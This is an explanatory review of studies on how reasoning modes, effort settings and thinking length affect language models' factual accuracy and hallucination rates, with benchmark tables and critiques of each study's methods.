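These faults can't explain the whole loss. Together they affected about 19% of DeepMath-Zero's wrong answers on TriviaQA. Even if the model would otherwise have answered all of those questions correctly, the faults would account for at most 12 or 13 of the 20 points it lost.

The paper also suggests that incomplete training damages a model's ability to estimate whether its answers are right. Part of the evidence is a test in which a small classifier reads the model's internal state and predicts whether its answer will be correct. But nine of the ten accuracies reported for the classifier are identical to the models' TriviaQA scores. One of them is 15.5%, while random guessing would get about 50%. The table probably repeats the TriviaQA scores by mistake, so it gives little support to this explanation.

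A bigger weakness in the comparison between recipes is that the baselines differ. The researchers compared three of the four models with both stages to a chat model or to the model's own non-reasoning mode, but they compared most of the other eight to a base model. They also gave the base models three example questions with answers, which helps those models respond in the right format. GLM-4-Z1-32B is the only model with both stages that they compared to a base model, and it gained 0.6 points on SimpleQA and 2.7 on TriviaQA. This gives some support to the full recipe, but it is a single case.

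The choice of baseline can reverse a result. The R1-distilled version of Qwen2.5-32B scored below its base model on both of Yao's tests. Zhang and colleagues tested the same two models without giving either any examples, and the distilled model led on PopQA, 33.2% to 28.1%. On medical codes, with four options per question, their base model scored 22.1%, below the 25% expected from guessing. It had probably failed to follow the question format, so a lead over it is weak evidence of greater knowledge.

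### Bigger models know more

Comparisons between reasoning and chat models can favor either type when the models differ in size. When OpenAI launched GPT-4.5, a very large chat model, in February 2025, it reported SimpleQA accuracy of 62.5%, compared with 15.0% for the small reasoning model o3-mini. GPT-4o, an earlier chat model, scored 38.2%. In April, OpenAI reported 49% for its larger reasoning model o3 and 20% for the small o4-mini. So o3 beat GPT-4o but lost to GPT-4.5, and both small reasoning models scored well below all three.

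OpenAI doesn't publish the sizes of these models, though it says that smaller models know less about the world. The GPT-5 models, released in August 2025, allow a closer comparison. OpenAI reported that the thinking model answered 55% of questions correctly and 40% incorrectly, compared with 46% and 47% for the main chat model.

The same confusion is possible on AA-Omniscience, a harder test from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis. Jackson and colleagues drew the 6,000 questions in its original version from academic and industry sources. The questions cover 42 topics in six fields, including law, health and software engineering. On their leaderboard in March 2026, GPT-5 got 28% right with minimal reasoning and 41% at high effort. GPT-5 mini got only 24% even at high effort, so someone who compared it only with GPT-5 at minimal reasoning would wrongly conclude that reasoning lowers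 accuracy.

Alibaba publishes its parameter counts, which makes it easier to compare the effects of reasoning and model size. The 122-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model scored 24.7% with reasoning, and the 397-billion-parameter model scored 24.3% without it, so in this family reasoning made up for a threefold difference in size.

### Accuracy and guessing in 2026

The March 2026 leaderboard also lists many models twice under the same name, with and without reasoning. The table shows a recent pair from each of nine developers. The leaderboard calculates "hallucination rate" only over the questions a model didn't get right, so the last column converts it to wrong answers as a share of all questions. Each arrow runs from the result without reasoning to the result with it.

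| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong answers, all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 45% → 46% | 76% → 61% | 42% → 33% |
| GPT-5.2 | 29% → 44% | 61% → 80% | 43% → 45% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 46% → 54% | 90% → 92% | 49% → 42% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 17% → 25% | 82% → 72% | 68% → 54% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 24% → 33% | 93% → 82% | 71% → 54% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 23% → 34% | 48% → 65% | 37% → 42% |
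| GLM-5 | 23% → 27% | 44% → 34% | 34% → 25% |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 24% → 31% | 80% → 89% | 60% → 61% |
| MiMo-V2-Flash | 15% → 25% | 75% → 91% | 64% → 68% |

Accuracy was higher with reasoning in all nine pairs, by 1 to 15 points. This is evidence against the view that reasoning adds nothing to recall. The number of wrong answers fell in five pairs and rose in four. For Gemini 3 Flash, the hallucination rate rose even though the number of wrong answers fell.

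Some of the higher accuracy comes from attempting more questions. If we ignore partly correct answers, Kimi K2.5 attempted about 60% of the questions without reasoning and 77% with it. Without reasoning, it was right on 38% of the questions it attempted. At that rate, attempting another 17% of the questions would have raised its accuracy by about 6.5 points. The actual rise was 11.4 points, and the questions it had not attempted were probably harder than average, so attempting more questions explains at most a little over half of the gain.

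Claude Opus 4.6, by contrast, attempted fewer questions with reasoning (79% against 87%) but got slightly more right. The change in guessing was even clearer in three older models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Their accuracy fell by 0.1 to 1.5 points with reasoning, while their hallucination rates fell by 12 to 23 points. For those models, reasoning seems to have improved the decision about whether to answer more than it improved recall.

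The best models have since scored much higher. In April 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy so far, 57%, but compared poorly with other leading models on hallucination. The company then removed questions that had become too easy, and the current version has 3,000, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. At the start of November 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy on this harder set, 68%, according to the leaderboard for Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*.

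Gemini 4 Carbon had the best net score, which is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Its net score of 54 and hallucination rate of 11% imply that it got about 59% of the questions right and 5% wrong. Claude Fable 5.1, with a net score of 46, got about 68% right and 22% wrong. Both were running at high reasoning settings, so even among the strongest reasoning models, a model that knows more doesn't necessarily guess less.

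### One pair, many different gaps

DeepSeek's V3 and R1 are the best pair of separate releases to compare because they share the same base and size. R1 beat V3 by 2.2 points on TriviaQA, about 5 on SimpleQA, 5.4 on AA-Omniscience, 8.3 on PopQA and 23.7 on medical codes. Their hallucination rates on AA-Omniscience were almost identical (89.5% and 89.4%), so a difference in willingness to answer is unlikely to explain R1's lead there.

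We still can't credit the lead to reinforcement learning, because the two models' fine-tuning data also differed and V3 had already had some indirect reasoning training. Zhang and colleagues say that comparing released pairs doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, and they ran separate training experiments to isolate it. We know even less about most other pairs, since developers rarely disclose all their training data and models that share a name may not share weights.

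Even a full account of the training would not show how much of R1's lead over V3 comes from its different weights and how much comes from writing more before it answers. When the structured prompt gave V3 some room to think, R1's lead on medical codes shrank by two thirds. The experiments did not test how much of that lead R1 would keep if it had to answer immediately.

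## The same model with reasoning switched on and off

A hybrid model usually answers factual questions better when it thinks first, mostly because thinking helps it recall facts it has stored but can't produce directly. Thinking also makes it get some questions wrong that it would otherwise have got right, but an average score doesn't show these losses separately.

Both modes share the same weights, so comparing them rules out differences in size, age and training data, which are the main problems with comparing products. Any remaining difference in results comes from the text the model writes before it answers, chance, or any difference in sampling settings.

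In *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) scored models' emotional support on scales from 1 to 10. They first concluded that reasoning made it worse, because three reasoning models scored about 2 points below chat models from the same developers. But the paired models differed in more than reasoning. For example, one pair compared OpenAI's o3 with the much newer GPT-5.4, and another compared DeepSeek-R1 with V3.2. The researchers withdrew the claim after testing 11 models with reasoning switched on and off. With reasoning on, three models scored significantly better and none scored significantly worse. The average change was +0.17 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.17 to +0.57. With only about 25 conversations per model, the test could have missed small effects, but a general loss of 2 points would have been obvious.

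Comparing the same model with reasoning on and off shows what the reasoning trace adds, but not whether training for reasoning improved or damaged the model's direct answers, because both modes use the model after that training.

### What a model stores and what it can recall

The most detailed on/off study of factual recall is *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, by researchers at Google and the Technion in Israel. They built a test called WikiProfile from the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia pages, with 2,150 facts and ten questions about each. One of the facts is that the bassist Bobby Paterson formed the Scottish band Love and Money with three former members of another band, Friends Again. The ten questions fall into three groups:

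- Two test whether the model has stored the fact. In one, the model reads the Wikipedia text up to the words "along with bassist" and has to continue it. In the other, it reads the same passage and then answers a question about the bassist's name.
- Four test whether the model can produce the fact without the passage. Two ask, in different wordings, who the bassist was. The other two reverse the fact and ask which band Paterson formed with those musicians.
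- Four are multiple-choice versions of the previous four.

The researchers tested 13 models from the GPT, Gemini and Gemma families, with and without thinking. Seven had built-in thinking. The other six (GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and four Gemma 3 models) did not, so the researchers prompted them to reason step by step. They collected eight responses per question in each mode, about 4.5 million in total, and used Gemini 2.5 Pro to grade them. A question's grade g is the fraction of its responses that are correct, after excluding refusals and partly correct answers.

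A fact counts as encoded if g is above 0.5 on at least one of the two storage questions. The researchers always kept thinking off for these questions so a model couldn't work out the answer from other facts. A fact counts as known if g is above 0.5 on all four of the questions without a passage. The two definitions give five profiles. The table shows the percentage of facts with each profile in four of the models.

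| Profile | Encoded? | Known? | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 | GPT-5.2 | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct recall | Yes | Without thinking | 72.2 | 61.6 | 56.6 | 36.2 |
| Recall with thinking | Yes | Only with thinking | 14.9 | 21.5 | 17.9 | 8.6 |
| Recall failure | Yes | In neither mode | 10.9 | 12.2 | 17.6 | 31.6 |
| Encoding failure | No | In neither mode | 1.6 | 4.0 | 6.8 | 23.1 |
| Inference without encoding | No | Only with thinking | 0.3 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.5 |

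Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 98% of the facts and GPT-5 95%. Without thinking, they failed to recall 26% and 34% of all the facts, respectively, despite having encoded them. Thinking cut those failures to 11% and 12%, recovering 58% of the encoded facts that Gemini 3 Pro had failed to recall and 64% of those that GPT-5 had. Across the seven models with built-in thinking, this recovery rate was roughly 40–65%. For facts that a model hadn't encoded, it was below 20%, although the best models had so few of these (about 40 for Gemini 3 Pro) that their individual rates are unreliable.

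This is the independent test of stored knowledge that the theoretical argument required. It is strong evidence against the idea that a direct answer already uses everything in the weights. *Thinking to Recall* reaches the same conclusion with different questions.

Model size mainly affects how much a model stores. Between the 1-billion and 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 models, encoding failures fell from 85% to 23%, but recall failures rose from 13% to 32%. The larger model had stored far more but still failed to recall much of it.

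### Rare facts and reversed questions

Recall failures were most common for facts from little-read Wikipedia pages. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 94.5% of the facts from the least-viewed fifth of pages and 99.5% of those from the most-viewed fifth. But without thinking it could recall only 63% of the rare facts it had encoded, compared with 85% of the popular ones. Thinking raised recall by 20 percentage points for rare facts and 11 for popular ones.

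Thinking helped Gemini 3 Pro recover more rare facts than popular ones in total, but the model had also missed more rare facts without thinking. It recovered about 55% of the rare facts it had missed and about 73% of the popular ones.

Reversed questions are also hard. Without thinking, GPT-5 could answer both wordings of the direct question for 83% of encoded facts, and both wordings of the reversed question for 74%. Thinking added 12 points to the first figure and 19 to the second, which narrowed the gap from nine points to about two. When the models could choose from four options, reversed questions were no harder than direct ones, and for nine of the 13 models they were easier. The models had therefore linked the two parts of a fact in both directions, but produced the answer less reliably when the question was reversed.

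With thinking switched on, most of the models with built-in thinking also answered more questions correctly nearly every time. More varied answers can't explain that gain, though they could explain why more questions got at least one right answer in eight attempts. In the three larger Gemma models, which reasoned only because of the prompt, more questions got at least one right answer but fewer got right answers consistently. The recovery rate was also lower with prompting, at 34% for GPT-4.1 and 21% for the largest Gemma model. Training a model to think may therefore matter for recall, though these models also differ in size, data and much else.

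### Is the definition of "encoded" too generous?

The definition of knowing a fact is deliberately stricter than the definition of encoding one. A model needs to pass only one of two questions to have encoded a fact, but four out of four to know it. If a model has an 80% chance of passing each question, independently of the others, it will encode 1 − 0.2² = 96% of the facts but know only 0.8⁴ = 41%, even though it is equally good at both kinds of question.

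Real results are not as independent as that, but the rule still makes a large difference. GPT-5 passed both direct questions for 83% of encoded facts, but all four questions for only about 65%. Someone who asks only direct questions, such as who played bass in Love and Money, would see about half as many recall failures as the profiles suggest.

The storage questions also come with a passage of about 100 words, and some of its details may help a model guess. The researchers chose facts they judged hard to guess from the passage, and Gemma 3 1B passed the test for only 14% of them, so the passages don't give most answers away. A much stronger model might still guess better from the same clues. Passages about events after the models' training data ended would be a good check, because any success on them would have to come from guessing.

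The findings don't depend on the 50% threshold. When the researchers raised it to 99%, the best models still had nearly all the facts encoded, and at every threshold they tried, thinking was the only way to recall more than 10% of the facts.

The choice of facts matters more. The researchers wanted facts that models had probably encoded, so they took them from Wikipedia, which developers almost certainly include in pretraining. The 95–98% figures don't apply to the obscure questions in SimpleQA or AA-Omniscience, where more of the errors may come from facts the model never stored.

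So "encoded" means that a model can produce the fact when given a long, helpful cue. That is a reasonable test of whether the fact is stored, but a weak test of useful knowledge. The benefit of thinking doesn't depend on this test, because the researchers used the same rule in both modes to judge whether a fact was known. That rule is strict, though, which magnifies the benefit. If thinking raises the chance of passing each of four independent questions from 90% to 95%, the share of facts that pass all four, and so count as known, rises from 66% to 81%.

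### Answers that thinking spoils

WikiProfile counts a fact as direct recall if the model knows it without thinking, even if the model gets it wrong after thinking. The 11–12% failure rates above are therefore slightly too low for a model that always thinks.

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) looked for this harm directly in *Mitigating Factual Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models via Mixed-Mode Advantage Regularization*. They ran five Qwen3 models with thinking on and off and compared the answers question by question. On TriviaQA, thinking raised the smallest model's accuracy from 24.70% to 31.64%. It corrected 12.32% of all answers but changed 5.38% from right to wrong, which is more than a fifth of the answers the model got right without thinking.

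The table gives results for the smallest and largest models on three factual tests and on GSM8K, which tests school mathematics. NQ_Open uses questions that people typed into Google. The last column gives the share of correct direct answers that became wrong when the model reasoned first.

| Test | Parameters | Accuracy, off → on | Corrected | Spoiled | Share of right direct answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
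| TriviaQA | 1.7 billion | 24.7% → 31.6% | 12.3% | 5.4% | 22% |
| | 32 billion | 61.2% → 65.1% | 10.2% | 6.3% | 10% |
| NQ_Open | 1.7 billion | 19.8% → 23.9% | 8.8% | 4.7% | 24% |
| | 32 billion | 47.0% → 49.0% | 9.6% | 7.6% | 16% |
| PopQA | 1.7 billion | 14.9% → 14.9% | 4.1% | 4.1% | 27% |
| | 32 billion | 26.9% → 29.6% | 7.1% | 4.4% | 16% |
| GSM8K | 1.7 billion | 74.2% → 89.1% | 16.8% | 1.8% | 2% |
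| | 32 billion | 92.4% → 96.3% | 5.0% | 1.1% | 1% |

On PopQA, thinking changed 8% of the smallest model's answers from right to wrong or from wrong to right. These changes cancelled out, so accuracy was the same in both modes and an ordinary evaluation would show no effect.

When asked which country administers Christmas Island, one model correctly answered Australia with reasoning off. With reasoning on, it confused the island with British territories and chose the United Kingdom. Unlike in a mathematics problem, the model had nothing to check its steps against. Wang and colleagues found phrases such as "Hmm, not sure" in many of the traces where reasoning turned a correct answer into a wrong one.

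Some of these flips must be due to chance, because the models sample their answers. If a model has a 50% chance of answering a question correctly in either mode, it will be right without thinking and wrong with it 25% of the time, and the reverse will happen just as often. If a fifth of TriviaQA were like that, chance would turn 5% of the answers from right to wrong, which is close to what the researchers observed. They don't report running the same mode twice, which would show how many flips to expect from chance. These flips don't bias the overall gain in accuracy, but they inflate both the number of answers that thinking appears to correct and the number it appears to make wrong.

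Wang and colleagues' training data provides better evidence that some flips are real. For the 4-billion-parameter model, they sampled six answers in each mode to 76,523 TriviaQA training questions. They kept the 5,660 questions on which one mode was right at least five more times than the other. Even if every answer in both modes had a 50% chance of being right, chance would have produced fewer than 500 such questions. So the two modes reliably differ on thousands of questions, although the paper doesn't report how many of them favoured the direct answer.

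### Training against the flips

In standard reinforcement learning for reasoning, every attempt in a group includes thinking. If all the attempts are wrong, the model learns nothing from them, even if it could have answered correctly without thinking.

Wang and colleagues' method, MARGO, adds direct answers to the group. For each question, the model makes six attempts with thinking and two without. A right answer earns +1 and a wrong one −1, plus a small bonus for correct formatting. If the six thinking attempts are wrong and the two direct ones are right, the average reward is −0.5. After the usual subtraction of the average and division by the standard deviation, each thinking attempt scores about −0.6 and each direct answer about +1.7, so training now discourages the reasoning that led to wrong answers.

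More generally, let μ_T and μ_N be the average rewards with and without thinking, and let α be the share of attempts with thinking, here 0.75. Before the division, a thinking attempt with reward R scores:

R − μ_T + (1 − α)(μ_T − μ_N)

The first part, R − μ_T, is the ordinary comparison with other thinking attempts. The rest raises the score when thinking helps on that question and lowers it when thinking hurts. The 8-billion-parameter model's responses got about 1% longer, so the method doesn't simply push the model to think less.

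The table shows average accuracy across six factual tests.

| Training | Mode tested | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Direct | 20.3% | 25.7% |
| None | Thinking | 22.8% | 27.6% |
| Reinforcement learning, thinking attempts only | Thinking | 23.3% | 27.9% |
| MARGO | Thinking | 25.5% | 29.6% |

All the training used the same questions, so the mixed groups seem to account for most of the improvement. With MARGO, the smaller model gave fewer spoiled answers on the three tests where the researchers counted them. Average scores on three mathematics competitions rose slightly, by 0.5 points for the smaller model and 1.5 for the larger.

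The choice of training questions mattered as much as the method. When the researchers trained the smaller model on random TriviaQA questions instead of those where the two modes clearly differed, it did no better than the untrained model with thinking on. They also trained a separate classifier to decide from the question alone whether the model should think. With the classifier, the smaller model averaged 21.5%, below the 22.8% it got by thinking every time, so it is apparently hard to tell in advance which questions the model will answer worse if it thinks.

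The improvement is modest. On TriviaQA, the smaller model rose from 46.1% to 49.1%. It would have scored 51.9% if it had always kept whichever of its two original answers was right. The largest reported gains are a little suspicious. The 8-billion-parameter model gained 44 right answers on the 1,000 questions of SimpleQA-Verified, but only about 34 on the full SimpleQA, which has more than four times as many questions. Corrections to the answer key might explain part of this difference. Qwen3-32B graded answers in both training and testing, so training may have favoured answers that this grader happens to accept.

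### When "off" still includes reasoning

Switching a model's thinking off removes only the separate reasoning trace. *HyperThink* (2026) points out that the response itself can still contain a step-by-step solution, so an on/off comparison may not compare reasoning with no reasoning. *Path-Lock Expert* (2026) found that hybrid models with thinking off wrote longer answers than a pure instruct model and still used some of the reflective words typical of reasoning traces.

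In *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026) measured how much results can be distorted when a model reasons in its "direct" answer. They found that 16 of the 20 published comparisons they examined did nothing to prevent this. They then tested 29 open-weight models with two kinds of direct answer. For a requested answer, they told the model to give only its final answer. For a forced answer, they wrote the opening of the answer into the model's reply and cut the reply off after 16 more tokens, which left no room to reason.

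On GSM8K, 43% of the requested answers were longer than 16 tokens, and 63% of those long answers contained reasoning. Even when the researchers forbade any working "under any circumstances", the models gave long answers a third of the time.

The effect was large for Alibaba's Qwen4-Max, the most accurate model in the mathematics tests. With its reasoning mode off, it gave long answers to 79% of the questions from MATH-500. Prompting it to think step by step raised its score by 16.0 points over its forced answers, but by only 2.7 points over its requested answers. If long answers are as accurate as full reasoning and short ones are as accurate as forced answers, the prompt could improve accuracy only on the 21% of questions with short answers. The predicted gain over the requested answers would then be 0.21 × 16.0 = 3.4 points, close to the actual 2.7.

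Some models do this much more than others, so the choice of baseline changes how they rank by gain from reasoning. Switching from requested to forced answers reversed the order of about one in five pairs of models. Among eight models with a built-in reasoning switch, it reversed 11 of 28 pairs on GSM8K.

The right baseline depends on the purpose. A company that will ask its models for direct answers should measure the gain from reasoning against the replies those models actually write. Measuring what written reasoning contributes requires the forced version, although cutting a reply short can disturb some models.

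These results come mostly from mathematics and logic, and the problem is probably smaller for short factual questions. On HotpotQA, where the models had to combine facts from supplied passages, few answers ran past 64 tokens, and only about 6% of the shorter ones contained reasoning. Still, neither study forced direct answers. WikiProfile asked for the answer alone, and Wang and colleagues allowed up to 8,192 tokens in both modes. If some of those direct answers included reasoning, the benefit of thinking is probably somewhat larger than the studies report.

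Researchers can no longer run this comparison on some leading models. Anthropic keeps thinking permanently on in Claude Fable 5.2, which adjusts how much it thinks. Anthropic's interface also rejects requests to disable thinking in Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, but accepts them for the smaller Haiku 5.5 at high effort or below. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists effort settings from "low" to "max" but no "none". OpenAI offers "none" in GPT-6.1 Terra but not in the more capable GPT-6.1 Sol.

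Researchers can compare low and high reasoning effort in models like these. But if a little thinking is enough to recall a fact, both settings will provide most of the benefit, so the difference between them will be small even if thinking helps a lot.

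## The same model given longer to think

On factual questions, the first few hundred tokens of thinking usually provide most of the benefit. Thinking longer rarely raises accuracy by more than a few points, but it can change how often a model answers, and therefore how many wrong answers it gives.

Zhao and colleagues tested GPT-5 on SimpleQA at several effort settings. At the minimal setting, it wrote no reasoning tokens and got 20.1% of the questions right. At low effort, it wrote 477 tokens on average and got 41.4% right. Higher settings used up to ten times as many tokens but improved accuracy little.

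Their paper's title says that this kind of scaling is "not effective" for knowledge-intensive tasks, meaning that the return on additional thinking flattens out. They note that thinking can still beat not thinking. The table compares six models with thinking off (or minimal) and with a small amount of thinking.

| Model | SimpleQA, right | SimpleQA, wrong | FRAMES, right | FRAMES, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
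| GPT-5 | 20.1% → 41.4% | 24.5% → 14.9% | 14.6% → 64.9% | 10.4% → 15.4% |
| GPT-5 mini | 15.0% → 22.1% | 82.4% → 40.6% | 22.0% → 47.1% | 61.9% → 30.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.6% → 22.4% | 29.1% → 48.1% | 16.9% → 32.8% | 25.1% → 25.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 23.0% → 25.9% | 37.5% → 46.3% | 50.4% → 52.8% | 42.0% → 37.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.8% → 3.3% | 77.1% → 30.0% | 8.3% → 17.0% | 64.3% → 37.4% |
| Qwen3-14B | 4.0% → 3.4% | 48.6% → 33.1% | 8.6% → 18.3% | 37.0% → 34.1% |

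With longer thinking, accuracy rose for every model on FRAMES, where questions require combining several facts, and for four of the six on SimpleQA. Part of GPT-5's 50-point gain on FRAMES came from attempting more questions, because it declined to answer 75% of them at its minimal setting.

### Three ways to lengthen thought

The main experiment started where that table ends, with models that were already thinking. Zhao and colleagues tested 14 reasoning models, all from 2025, on 800 questions from SimpleQA, all 824 from FRAMES, and 600 from FACTS Parametric, a test of things people commonly want to know (one question is "highest hockey stadium in india"). The models had no search tool. The researchers made them think longer in three ways:

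- For OpenAI's models and Grok-3 mini, they raised the reasoning effort setting.
- For Gemini 2.5 and Claude Sonnet 4, they raised the token budget, from 256 to 2,048 tokens for Gemini and from 1,024 to 4,096 for Claude.
- For Qwen3 and the distilled DeepSeek models, they used budget forcing. Each time the model tried to stop thinking, the software added the word "Wait" and made it continue, up to 12 times.

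Budget forcing is the least natural of these, because it keeps a model thinking after it has finished. *Does Thinking More Always Help?*, a paper on reasoning tasks in general, reports that prompts like "Wait" raise accuracy at first and then lower it. The paper attributes this to more variable answers, not better reasoning.

Accuracy hardly changed for most of the 14 models when they were given longer to think. The small model o4-mini used more than eight times as many tokens at high effort as at low, but its accuracy stayed almost the same on all three tests. Claude Sonnet 4 gained less than 2 points while its reasoning traces nearly tripled in length. GPT-5 and gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model from OpenAI, gained 3 to 5 points on FRAMES between low and medium effort and nothing more at high effort.

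The two Gemini models were an exception. On SimpleQA, both gained over 6 points as their budget rose from 256 to 1,024 tokens, though doubling it to 2,048 didn't help further. The smallest budget often cut off their reasoning. One FRAMES question asks who would have been Prime Minister when Princess Diana was ten if she had been born three years earlier. With 256 tokens, Gemini 2.5 Pro worked out that she would have been born in 1958, then ran out of tokens and answered Harold Macmillan. With 512, it also worked out that she would have turned ten in 1968, and correctly named Harold Wilson.

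"No change" here means no large change. With 800 questions and accuracy around 40%, the standard error of a single score is about 1.7 points, so the experiment could easily miss a real gain of 2 points. It does rule out a gain close to the size of the one GPT-5 got from its first 477 tokens.

### Longer thinking and the decision to answer

The number of wrong answers changed much more than the number of right ones. On SimpleQA, raising reasoning effort from low to high increased the hallucination ratio by 9 points for GPT-5, 12 for o3-mini, over 15 for GPT-5 mini and 25 for gpt-oss-20b.

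This can happen while accuracy stays nearly flat. Suppose a model at low effort attempts 60 of 100 questions and gets 30 right. At high effort it gives the same 60 answers and also attempts 20 questions it had declined, getting 2 right and 18 wrong.

| | Low effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 30 | 32 |
| Wrong | 30 | 48 |
| Declined | 40 | 20 |
| Share of attempts that were right | 50% | 40% |

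From low to high effort, accuracy rises by 2 points and the share of wrong answers rises by 18. A leaderboard based on accuracy would rank high effort above low, but someone who acts on the answers would probably prefer low effort, because nine out of ten of the extra answers are wrong.

Zhao and colleagues checked whether real models behave this way by finding the questions that a model got wrong at high effort but not at low effort. On SimpleQA, gpt-oss-20b had declined to answer 95% of these questions at low effort. On the other two tests, the figure was over 85%.

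The 95% figure is slightly weaker evidence than it seems. A new wrong answer can only replace a right answer or an abstention, and a model that gets few answers right has far more abstentions to replace. If it had 5 right answers and 60 abstentions, and new errors replaced these at random, 92% would still replace abstentions. The totals are better evidence, because if wrong answers rise by 25 points while accuracy stays flat, abstentions must have fallen by about 25 points.

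Two models, however, gave fewer wrong answers when they thought for longer. On SimpleQA, Grok-3 mini's rate of wrong answers fell by 4.4 points at high effort, and the rate for a distilled 14-billion-parameter Qwen model fell by over 12 points when the researchers made it keep thinking. In about nine out of ten cases where a wrong answer disappeared, the model had declined to answer rather than found the right answer.

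GPT-5 mini got 82% of SimpleQA questions wrong with minimal reasoning, 41% at low effort, and roughly 56% at high effort. More thinking therefore appears to cause hallucinations if high effort is compared only with low, but to prevent them if it is compared with minimal.

Spending the same computation on separate attempts has a different effect from thinking longer. Zhao and colleagues sampled up to 15 answers per question from five models and took the most common one. Accuracy again stayed flat for most models, but wrong answers fell for all five, by 8 points for GPT-5 mini and by more than 15 for the distilled Qwen model. Most of the avoided errors on SimpleQA became abstentions, probably because separate guesses at an unknown fact tend to disagree, so no single wrong name is more common than "I don't know". In one long trace, an early guess influences everything after it.

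### When a model rarely declines

If longer thinking produces more wrong answers mainly because the model abstains less, a model that almost never abstains shouldn't give more wrong answers when it thinks longer. Aijaz, Ranjan and colleagues (2026) provide a test of this in *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private*. They wrote questions about 791,060 facts from Arabic Wikipedia, most of them obscure, and ran gpt-oss-120B on about 150,000 of those questions at three effort levels. The table shows their results for questions in Arabic.

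| Effort | Reasoning tokens | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 82 | 17.9% | 80.8% | 1.3% |
| Medium | 370 | 21.6% | 75.9% | 2.5% |
| High | 1,499 | 23.8% | 73.6% | 2.6% |

Wrong answers fell by 7 points, mostly because right answers replaced them. Aijaz and colleagues describe their findings as consistent with Zhao's. The two do agree that extra tokens bring diminishing gains, since the first 290 or so raised accuracy by 3.7 points and the next 1,130 by only 2.2. But their hallucination results are the opposite of Zhao's.

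Even these gains are probably overestimates. At high effort, almost half the responses hit the 8,000-token limit before the model had finished thinking, and the researchers excluded questions on which too few attempts finished. The model is more likely to run out of space on questions it can't answer, so the remaining questions are easier than average. A stricter measure counts a fact as known only if at least 75% of up to eight answers are right. On that measure, going from medium to high effort raised the score by 1.5 points in Arabic and lowered it by 0.3 in English.

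*PhantomBench* (2026) also found no general rise in hallucination with more thinking, even in gpt-oss-20b, which had the biggest increase in Zhao's experiment. That model hallucinated less at medium effort than at low. Many of the longer traces again ran past the token limit, which makes the comparison less certain.

So the effect of longer thinking on hallucination varies. Zhao and colleagues told most of their models to answer only when sure, so at low effort the models often abstained, and longer thinking could turn those abstentions into guesses. In a second test without that instruction, wrong answers were far more common even at low effort, exceeding 90% for Qwen3-8B, and no model tested showed a consistent fall in wrong answers as thinking increased.

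### Guesses that harden

A model given longer to think can become more likely to attempt an answer even though it has learned nothing new. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this is confirmation bias, meaning that the model settles on a guess and then produces support for it.

In the main example, gpt-oss-20b had to name the year the computer scientist John Mylopoulos became a Fellow of the AAAI, an association for artificial intelligence research. At low effort, it considered 2011, 2012 and 2014, then declined to answer. At high effort, it tried 2008 and 2004, suggested "maybe" 2005, and then supported 2005 with a CV and a web page that it could not look up. It answered 2005, but the correct year is 1993. It also stated in its trace that the first Fellows were named in 2001, which would rule out 1993.

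Gemini 2.5 Flash did something similar when asked for the amount of a bail bond set in 2006, which was $3,000. With a limit of 256 tokens, it ran out and declined to answer. With 512, the summary of its thinking cited CNN and *The New York Times* as confirming $2 million, although the model had no search tool.

The researchers also measured where the eventual wrong answer first appeared in gpt-oss-20b's traces. On SimpleQA it appeared 45.7% of the way through at low effort and 17.2% of the way through at high effort. They conclude that wrong answers appear earlier with more thinking, but the percentages don't show this, because the traces also got more than eight times longer. If a typical trace grew from 200 to 1,600 tokens, the wrong answer would first appear at about token 91 at low effort and token 275 at high effort. The model would have thought for longer before reaching the wrong answer,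 and then continued for much longer afterwards.

They also found that the wrong answer recurs more often in longer traces, but longer traces have more room for anything to recur. Traces that end in right answers would be a useful comparison, because the model might repeat and support its first guess just as much in those. If so, repetition would make the model more confident whether or not it was right. The examples make confirmation bias plausible, but to show that the invented support causes the wrong answers, researchers would have to remove it and see whether the model then declines to answer.

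### Larger budgets and missing facts

Thinking longer helps a model much more when it can find the information it lacks. In the BrowseComp-Plus experiment by Zhao and colleagues, longer thinking raised GPT-5 mini's accuracy by about 12 points with a search tool and not at all without one. One of the 200 questions asks for the name of a 1980s animated movie, given that a 2023 article discusses allegory in it and that the article's author shares a name with the winner of an architecture medal.

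With search, longer thinking also cut the share of wrong answers from 16.6% to 8.0%. The model attempted slightly more questions (61%, up from 58%) and got 87% of those right, up from 71%. Without search, longer thinking raised the share of wrong answers by more than 10 percentage points.

Zhang, Bjerva and Biswas (2025), in *Scaling Reasoning can Improve Factuality in Large Language Models*, seem to contradict the closed-book result. They analysed about 1.7 million reasoning traces and report that more computation consistently improved factual accuracy by 2–8%. They fine-tuned six Qwen2.5 chat models, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, on traces from two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, and tested them on 22,600 questions, many of which require linking several facts.

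Only a small part of this study varied how long a model thinks. The researchers tested two versions of the 32-billion-parameter model on 1,000 questions, capping their thinking at six lengths from 256 to 8,192 tokens. Accuracy rose up to 2,048 tokens and then levelled off. But the traces used for training averaged about 700 to 1,450 tokens, depending on their source, so a cap of 256 would have cut most attempts short. Much of the gain probably came from letting the model finish, as it did for Gemini. In both studies, more thinking added little beyond the length at which models normally finish.

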